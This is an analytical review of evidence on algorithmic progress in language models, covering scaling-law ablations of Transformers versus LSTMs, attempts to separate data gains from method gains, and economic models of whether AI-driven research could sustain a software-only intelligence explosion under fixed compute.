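I don't think the remaining gap, or its small size, means much. The 22,000× is very uncertain, and the reconstruction has changed a lot between versions. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026 gives 6,930×, twice the figure in the current version.

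They also extrapolated far beyond their data. By the 6ND rule, their largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the fit covers little more than one order of magnitude, and they extended it by another four or five. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain, which makes that conclusion much more reliable than the total.

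### The rate depends on the reference

An innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look like steady progress long after its discovery. With the exponents of 0.08 and 0.10 and compute growing fourfold a year, the measured gain from a single switch grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or 41 percent, each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, argues that much of the progress implied by the eight-month halving time comes from effects of this kind.

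Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate depends on the reference by imagining a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. This is because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts models save the same 2× over ordinary Transformers at every size.

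The reference method should match the question a forecast is meant to answer. A forecast of how much less compute today's capabilities will need should compare new methods with today's best method. A forecast that uses an older reference can still be correct, but only if it uses the older method's scaling law throughout. For example, suppose a developer increases a Transformer's training compute 10,000-fold. An LSTM's compute would have to increase about 350,000-fold to achieve the same improvement. Putting 350,000 into the Transformer's scaling law would count the Transformer's steeper exponent twice.

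### Designing the experiment

If each run uses four times as much compute as the one before, all the smaller runs together use about a third as much as the largest. It is therefore better to spread the sizes widely, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, than to put them close together.

The range of training sizes matters because small errors in the fitted exponents have a larger effect the further a researcher extrapolates. Suppose a researcher tests six sizes of each method, the true exponents are 0.08 and 0.10, and reducible loss varies randomly by 1 percent from run to run. Extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond the middle of the range then gives a typical error in the CEG of about 1.5× if the sizes cover three orders of magnitude, and more than 3× if they cover only one. These figures assume that the power law continues to hold, which the small runs cannot guarantee.

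Each size also needs its own settings. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, using 5 percent of the normal training data for each trial. They estimated the best rate at each width and fitted a curve to predict it for every size in the main experiment. Eight trials used 40 percent as much compute as one normal run, but they can give the wrong rate if the best learning rate differs between short and long runs. They mostly kept the other settings fixed.

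The biggest worry is that the LSTM baseline may be poorly tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By their scaling law, that drop is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is roughly the Transformer's whole advantage at small scale. If further tuning raised the LSTM's scaling exponent from 0.067 to 0.075, the Transformer's advantage would grow in proportion to compute to the power 0.24 instead of 0.39.

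The amount of training data can also change the shape of the fitted curve. For the scaling runs, Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation. Stopping too soon would leave out some of the best results, while training for too long does no harm because the fit excludes points where a larger model reached the same loss with less compute.

Exponents can be compared only between models that use the same tokenizer and data. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Another group that used the same tokenizer found 0.092 to 0.106, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154.

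The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2017. A university group could afford to repeat them with a better-tuned LSTM, or extend them by a factor of 100 with a moderate grant. The group could also test the scaling law by fitting it to the smaller runs and checking how well it predicts the largest ones. If the law fails to predict a run ten times larger, it shouldn't be trusted for one a million times larger.

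### Would progress slow if training runs stopped growing?

Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, that limited compute could prevent a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. He reasoned that the most valuable innovations, above all the Transformer, deliver most of their benefit at large scale, and that developers need a lot of compute to find them and confirm that they work. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would mostly find small improvements.

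Josephson guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The published estimates that Sanderson and colleagues collected give 86 to 89 percent on a logarithmic scale, close to the 88 percent from the scaling experiments. The published estimates and the experiments aren't very independent, since the Transformer dominates both.

The weaker step in Josephson's argument is the inference that innovations with large benefits at scale are hard to discover with little compute. The Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and eight old chips were enough to show that its advantage grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments. The improved split between model size and data fits the argument much better, because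 its benefit is barely visible below 10²⁰ FLOP. So only one of the two innovations that matter most in the historical record was hard to detect with little compute.

A more modest conclusion is that measured efficiency would rise more slowly if compute were frozen, because old innovations would stop becoming more valuable. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates this slowdown in its 2026 analysis *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the scaling results. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

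Most of that 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer. In the current version of the results, removing both scale-dependent innovations leaves a gain of 2.6× over the six years to 2023, a halving time of more than four years. A forecaster who expects a freeze but no new innovation as important as the Transformer should therefore expect much slower progress in pre-training than the 13-month figure implies.

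Two innovations are a small sample, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter thought the results made a software-only explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes produced about 90 percent of the gain, nobody knows what a third might do. Someone else agreed that the sample was small but pointed out that none of the other improvements had been large, which could mean that returns were already diminishing.

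Two events between 2012 and 2023 are statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 45 years to one every 18 months. One of the two corrected a mistake, and developers can't make that correction again. This uncertainty is a good reason to widen a forecast's range, but I don't think it is a reason to raise its central estimate.

Mixture-of-experts may be a third scale-dependent innovation. Forethought cites two studies in which its benefit grew with scale, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. A commenter in *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* found gains of 3× and 6× in a further study, depending on how much of the network each token used, and argued that many comparisons understate the benefit because they don't give mixture-of-experts models enough data. If these studies are right, scale-dependent innovations matter even more than the 88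 percent suggests, which supports Josephson's premise. But they are also more common than the original sample implied, so a freeze might not prevent the next one.

Closed companies may have found other improvements and kept them secret. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and very occasionally of about 10×. Amodei guessed that the combined gain had reached about 4× a year.

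*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that figures like this double-count some gains. If a company buys more chips, its training may at first run them less efficiently, say at 40 percent of their maximum speed instead of 60. Engineers who restore the old speed could claim a 1.5× improvement, but an outsider would already have counted the full benefit as growth in compute. This seems plausible, though the post's author admits to having no experience training language models. Amodei's estimate also doesn't separate out the gains that depend on scale, so it can't settle what would happen in a freeze.

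Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If better methods made both the old and new recipes in the 0.08 and 0.10 example ten times as efficient, the same chips could do the work of ten times as many, and the new method's gain would rise by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Software progress would make some scale-dependent innovations visible without new hardware, but slowly, since efficiency would have to improve 10,000-fold to raise the gain tenfold.

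Tom Davidson, who studies take-off, makes a related objection. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can now afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of powerful H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. This explains well why rich companies have an advantage over poor ones, but it weakens the case for a bottleneck inside a rich company, because a freeze would leave that company with all the chips it needs for experiments of this size.

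The timing of a freeze could matter too. Forethought points out that if training runs first grew to 10³² FLOP, there might be many methods that are useful only at that scale and that researchers haven't had time to find. Progress could then be faster than the historical rate at fixed compute, at least until researchers had found the easiest of them. A freeze after several years of slow growth would leave fewer such methods to discover.

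These measurements all concern pre-training loss, and nobody has a comparable curve for post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind recent reasoning models, to depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving sooner than large ones. An experiment would be hard to design, because the result would also depend on the earlier data and pre-training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well the learned skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

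## Separating better data from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed while they changed the method, but developers usually change both. A language model from 2025 differs from one from 2019 in its architecture, optimizer and training data, and a trend line includes all three differences in its estimate of algorithmic progress.

Data's share of the gain also depends on the test. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks better training data barely improves perplexity on a fixed set of texts but helps a lot on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. He is probably right unless the new data resemble the test. For example, training on a mix that included Wikipedia cut a model's perplexity on WikiText by about a third.

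Forecasters need to separate better data from better algorithms because the two may respond differently to extra inputs. A new architecture costs little to copy once someone has found it, but developers have to pay for expert-written examples for each new skill. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that progress from data may depend less on larger training runs, so better data might keep AI improving even if compute stopped growing.

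In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt remarks that many past improvements to pre-training data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, filtering the text differently, training a model and checking whether it does better. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have mostly improved data by extracting what people already know. Once AI is better than the top experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, which is harder. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown but not to stop progress from accelerating. It adds that the effect may be small, since data in many areas are already close to expert level and progress there may not have slowed.

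### The grid

To separate the effects, a researcher can train the old and new methods on both the old and new data, with equal compute for each of the four combinations. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, proposed this experiment with recipes and data from 2022 and 2025. Suppose it gave these made-up compute-equivalent gains over the old method on old data:

| | Old data | New data |
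|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1× | 4× |
| New method | 2× | 12× |

The rows give the data effect, which is 4× with the old method and 6× with the new one. The columns give the method effect, which is 2× on old data and 3× on new data. The new method and new data together give 12×, which is 1.5 times the 8× (4 × 2) expected if the effects were independent. This interaction means that the new method makes better use of the new data.

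Better data and a better method together give a 12× gain, which is all a trend line would show. The data gives 4× with the old method and 6× with the new one, while the method gives 2× with the old data and 3× with the new. A Shapley value on a logarithmic scale divides the interaction equally between them, crediting data with √(4 × 6), or 4.9×, and the method with √(2 × 3), or 2.4×. Data's share of the gain on that scale is 64 percent.

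Each combination of data and algorithms needs the same careful tuning as any ablation. The researcher also has to compare the models on the same outside test, not by their loss on their own training text, because tidy text is easier to predict than messy text.

### A grid covering seven years

The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment used seven model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

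The experimenters used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best balance of model size and data for each combination they tested. Every run used the same tokenizer. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

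They concluded that the gains from better data and better algorithms are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the grid. Their compute figures suggest otherwise. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, and the top of the error range is only 20×. A simple sum can predict scores well even when the compute gains don't multiply. The grid also had only one run per combination.

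If the experimenters measured both the data gain and the recipe gain from the 2019 baseline, the two gains overlap by a factor of three. Splitting the overlap equally gives about 7× for data and 2.1× for recipes, so data's share is still about 72 percent.

That share may not apply to other benchmarks. On OLMES, which mostly tests knowledge of ordinary English prose, models trained on the Pile, which also includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the two datasets differently.

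It may not apply to larger models either. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from careful filtering, while a large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Many method improvements also make large training runs possible, which has no value in a small run. *DataDecide* (2025) is a set of models trained on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to test how well small models predict which data will be best for larger ones. Researchers can use it to study the data effect at different sizes, and adding a second training method would turn it into a grid of data and methods at each size.

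Most of the text collections in the seven-year grid are selections from the same public archive of web pages. The experiment doesn't cover synthetic data or examples written by experts, so it could easily understate the contribution of data at leading companies.

### Measuring progress with the data fixed

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by Hans Gundlach, estimates the effect of new algorithms alone. Gundlach calls this effect "dark energy", and it grows as models scale up. He analysed the records of the nanoGPT speedrun instead of training models himself. The speedrun's entrants all train on the same filtered web text, FineWeb.

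The compute needed on the contest's main track fell about 30-fold. The contest started in 2024, but its baseline is a reproduction of GPT-2, so Gundlach treats the gain as progress since 2019. Over seven years, the gain averages 1.61× a year, far slower than a rate calculated from the start of the contest. Engineering that saved time without saving FLOP added only about 1.1×.

Gundlach notes that an ablation study he co-wrote implies nearly the same rate as the speedrun, 1.58× a year, for models at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2012 to 2023. This is weak confirmation, because the ablation figure includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun started with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the ablations imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks only work for small models and that the ablation study missed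 some innovations.

He also made a rough estimate of the data effect. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, using under 30 billion tokens of educational web text, while OpenAI had used about 100 billion, counting repeats. To match the smallest GPT-2, Karpathy needed under 10 billion tokens, a tenfold reduction. Multiplying this by the 30-fold gain from better methods gives a combined gain of about 300×, or 2.2× a year.

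But OpenAI probably went through GPT-2's training text about ten times, and the smallest model was too small for that much data. Much of the tenfold saving therefore came from using data better. Gundlach thinks better data quality alone gave a 2× to 4× gain, which is 12 to 24 percent of the 300× gain on a logarithmic scale.

This is far below the 72 percent from the grid. One reason is that speedrun entrants spent nearly two years tuning for a single loss, which increased the method gain, whereas the grid used recipes that developers built for general use. The grid also measured only benchmark scores, where data helps most. Gundlach finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

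### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five parts:

| Part | Examples | His estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | Up to about 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
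| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, filtering | Large on benchmarks, but he has no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, tools, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

The 10× comes from guesses of about 3× for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5× for several smaller changes and 2× for methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. That is about 1.3× a year, close to the 1.24× for recipes in the seven-year grid.

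Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a Karpathy project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core method, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. These factors multiply to 600, but many other combinations would too. As he says, anyone could download nanochat and check. Training it on OpenWebText would directly test the 8× estimate for data.

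One reply to the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. It listed many others used in DeepSeek and Kimi models, and claimed that Muon alone gives about a 2× gain. The list is a good reason to suspect 10× is too low, but optimizer gains have often shrunk in fair retests.

According to the same reply, engineering had contributed much less than 20×. Large training runs reached about 30 percent of their chips' maximum speed in 2019, and several since 2022 have reached 38 to 55 percent, a gain of less than 2×. Byrnes accepted the figures and now describes much of the engineering work as keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grow.

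Long-context experiments also show that more data can't always make up for a weaker architecture. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo-2, gave models with different architectures further training on long passages. The worst architecture performed worse after 50 billion tokens than the Llama architecture did after 1 billion.

### The case that data did most of the work

Beren's main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025. It performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, though their architectures and training setups are almost identical. Beren credits larger datasets that are much closer to the skills that benchmarks test, and compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. The two models also differ in post-training and in the amount of data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from data quality. Beren admits to having no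 detailed evidence.

Ho is sympathetic to this view. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his estimate of 10× progress a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that differences in their algorithms could explain a gap that large, and thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both matter. But at 3× a year, the gap would be about 700×, and algorithms could explain much more of it.

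He also has doubts. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. His 2024 study attributed most of its measured gain to data efficiency, but sometimes attributed it to parameters instead after small changes to the fit. Data efficiency in that study isn't the same as data quality, since a better method can also learn more from each token.

It is hard to separate the effects of better data and better algorithms by comparing finished models. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's post saw this as a large efficiency gain without distillation or purchased data. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either better data or secret methods could explain the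 result.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress. He describes it as messy work that depends on looking through data and building intuition. While developing the open model Tülu 3, his team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. He therefore doubts that AI systems good at optimising a narrow score will speed up research very much.

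A reply to Lambert points out that forecasts of rapid take-off already assume AI that can do all of AI research, including work on data, and adds that developers could reward a model for insights that improve small models. Greenblatt's remark about trial and error also counts against Lambert, at least for pre-training data. Lambert's experience is better evidence about how researchers work today than about how much of the past gain came from data.

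### Where the split breaks down

Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into the grid. An old method that only predicts text can't use a set of problems with an automatic checker, and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from without them. If the problems and the method are introduced together, all of the gain comes from the interaction between them. Once reinforcement learning exists, a researcher can still compare older and newer versions of both the problems and the method.

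The compute is also harder to count. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, in which a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the successful attempts. An equal-compute comparison has to include the compute used for all the attempts.

A pre-training grid leaves out post-training, so it would probably miss most of the recent gains. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. Training a model to reason doesn't lower this loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the graph, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and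 reasoning. He notes that a change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison.

When a model trains on synthetic data from a stronger model, its own training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, as in catch-up by distillation. One solution is to add a share of the stronger model's training compute to the total. Even then, researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from better data or better algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's post would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it.

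The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that data must drive progress because open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Developers can collect data from a rival's public service, but can't see its training tricks. The fast catch-up is some evidence for this, but developers also learn methods from published papers, so it doesn't prove that data matters more than algorithms.

If test answers have leaked into the newer text, the resulting improvement would look like a data effect in a grid. Researchers can search the training data for test questions, or use a test written after they collected the newest text. Neither precaution helps when a company buys practice material. Lambert says AI companies commonly pay for new training data that looks practically identical to questions in popular evaluations. Testing the same skill in an unfamiliar format would show how much of the improvement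 carries over.

Outside researchers can't run the most informative grid, because companies keep their best data secret. The Dwarkesh Podcast experimenters suggest comparing what companies spend on data, compute and researchers to infer the value of data. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on each should buy about the same amount of progress. A forecaster could then use spending to learn something about the value of a little more data, but not how much of the past gain came from data.

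## Measuring what more researchers and more compute add

Ablations and scaling experiments measure what an innovation is worth, but not how much research it took to find. A forecaster needs to know this whenever the amount of research may change sharply, either because AI systems start doing it or because a company can't get more chips. The usual tool is a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it is

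growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the proportional gain per year.
- I is research input, which combines researchers' labour with the compute they use for experiments.
- θ is a constant that depends on the units.
- λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the input brings twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, it brings only 1.4 times the growth, because teams duplicate each other's work.
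- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same input brings 29 percent less growth after each doubling of efficiency.

Suppose efficiency doubles and a company wants to keep growing at the same rate. The last term has shrunk by a factor of 2^β, so research input must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to make up for it. The return on research is r = λ/β. If r is 2, research input has to rise 1.4-fold for each doubling of efficiency. If r is 0.5, it has to rise fourfold. In other words, r is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research input buys. (When research grows at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so it doesn't matter which of them one counts.)

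### Why growth needs r above 1

If AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β, meaning that r is above 1.

For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 16 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would take a little over three years under the formula, though physical limits would stop progress long before that. If λ is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the last.

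This assumes that twice the efficiency gives exactly twice the AI labour. That is true by definition if A measures how efficiently a company can run its models. If A measures training efficiency, a gain could also make the models smarter, which might be worth more than extra copies. If each doubling of efficiency quadrupled useful labour, growth would speed up whenever r was above 0.5.

Limited compute raises the threshold. A common way to combine labour L and compute K is the Cobb–Douglas formula:

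I = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

ε is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1 percent. If compute stops growing and AI labour grows in proportion to A, research input grows only as A^(1−ε). Self-sustaining growth then requires (1−ε) × r to be above 1, so if ε is two thirds, r has to be above 3.

### An estimate from OpenAI's figures

During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used this to estimate r in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, with figures for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022:

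| Quantity | Growth per year, natural logarithm | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7× |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0× |

With ε estimated at 0.67, research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. With compute frozen, the relevant figure is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.3, far below the level required for self-sustaining growth.

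The value of ε comes from OpenAI's spending. Suppose a company spends $67 of every $100 in its research budget on compute and $33 on staff. One percent more compute costs 67 cents, and one percent more staff costs 33 cents. If the company has divided its budget well, the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of progress, so the extra compute must add about twice as much as the extra staff. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives a compute share of 59 percent. The share rises to about 75 percent after counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader definition of research. Ho and Whitfill took the average, about 67 percent.

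Changing ε within that range moves r only from 0.99 to 0.93, but it moves the frozen-compute figure from 0.40 to 0.23. Ho and Whitfill also measured compute growth in dollars, which somewhat understates it because a dollar buys more computation every year. If computation per dollar grows by 30 percent a year, r falls to 0.83.

The rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r × (1−ε), compute frozen |
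|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.7 |

With these inputs, efficiency would have to rise about 33-fold a year for research to sustain itself on fixed compute. Only a few of the catch-up estimates are that high, and they measure how quickly followers copy leaders. The top row is also a serious possibility, since larger training runs may have produced part of the measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite pre-training progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale, based on scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

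Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look less likely, but also ignored innovations that only help at large scale, which made it look more likely. It doesn't conclude which error matters more.

### Different inputs, different answers

In a newer estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all grow threefold a year, which gives an r of exactly 1. The budget shares don't affect this result because every input grows at the same rate. But the estimate leaves out the compute that companies use to run AI systems as research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input is therefore probably growing faster than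 before, and a formula that assumes steady growth fits this period poorly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running a model with a fixed score on a set of science questions. This measure suits the question well because lower running costs let a company run more AI researchers. Combined with three estimates based on training, it gives an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

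That calculation doesn't include experiment compute. Including it, with Ho and Whitfill's values for compute growth and compute's share of the budget, would give an r of 0.80, or 0.26 if compute were frozen. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out one of the biggest potential limits on progress. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price figures in April 2024.

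Other researchers count published papers as a measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill did this too, for language models and computer vision. The table combines their results with others that Tadepalli lists:

| Field and measure | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
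| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, OpenAI staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |

For language models, measuring research input by counting papers gives an r about twice as high as using OpenAI's figures. If efficiency grew threefold a year in both cases, the higher estimate implies that research input grew about 1.8-fold a year and the lower one 3.2-fold. Ho and Whitfill divide all the estimates by three to allow for frozen compute, which brings every central value below 1, though the top of the range for language models is still slightly above 1.

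Neither measure of research input is good. The measure based on language model papers leaves out useful research from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers and came largely from computer vision. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research that the company draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would reduce the growth of research input and raise r. But outside ideas may be less useful to a leading company, because nobody has tested them on large models.

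The output data are worse in one respect, because they consist of a single average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They also could not reliably estimate λ and β separately from one number. Earlier estimates often gave a λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The estimated ratio of λ to β may still be about right.

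Tadepalli estimates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, and learning the growth of research staff would remove 11 percent. Both figures depend on the model being correct. Jones designed his model for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so using it for a thousandfold increase in researchers within months is a big extrapolation. With enough researchers, it would allow enormous progress in five minutes, although experiments take time to finish.

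### When labour can't replace compute

Cobb–Douglas assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing benefit. The formula for constant elasticity of substitution (CES) drops that assumption:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is effective research, and α is compute's share at the starting point, where K and L are both set to 1. ρ controls how easily one input replaces the other, but economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies raise the ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

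If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal shares and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited number of highly capable AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of about 30 at most. Increasing labour 10-fold would speed it up 2.8×, 1,000-fold 10×, and 100,000-fold 20×.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, equal shares | Ceiling, compute share 0.67 |
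|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 2.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 7× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 55× |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's compute share, which lowers the 30× ceiling to about 7×. The 30× figure depends on equal shares, which people often don't mention when they quote it.

A ceiling on research effort, even a high one, also stops an explosion eventually. Near the ceiling, more labour adds almost nothing to effort while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

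### Four companies and two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In terms of r, their conditions for an explosion on fixed compute are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1−ε) × r must be above 1.
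- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises.

They find the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, comes from comparing research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies responded by raising compute per employee by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in the relative price of labour. The estimated σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

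Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used in its training runs. They did this because a company that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments too, so its researchers can be short of compute even when they have far more of it than before. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that labour and experiments are almost perfect complements.

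The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is measured in FLOPs, this suggests that it is replacing labour, because the companies bought more of it as it got cheaper. If compute is measured in frontier experiments, this suggests that labour cannot replace it, because the companies spent more on it even as its price rose.

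The data don't show which of these interpretations is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second regression, and the estimate of σ depends on how the number of employees changed with prices. A good fit is almost guaranteed, so the regression's R² of 0.98 is no reason to trust it.

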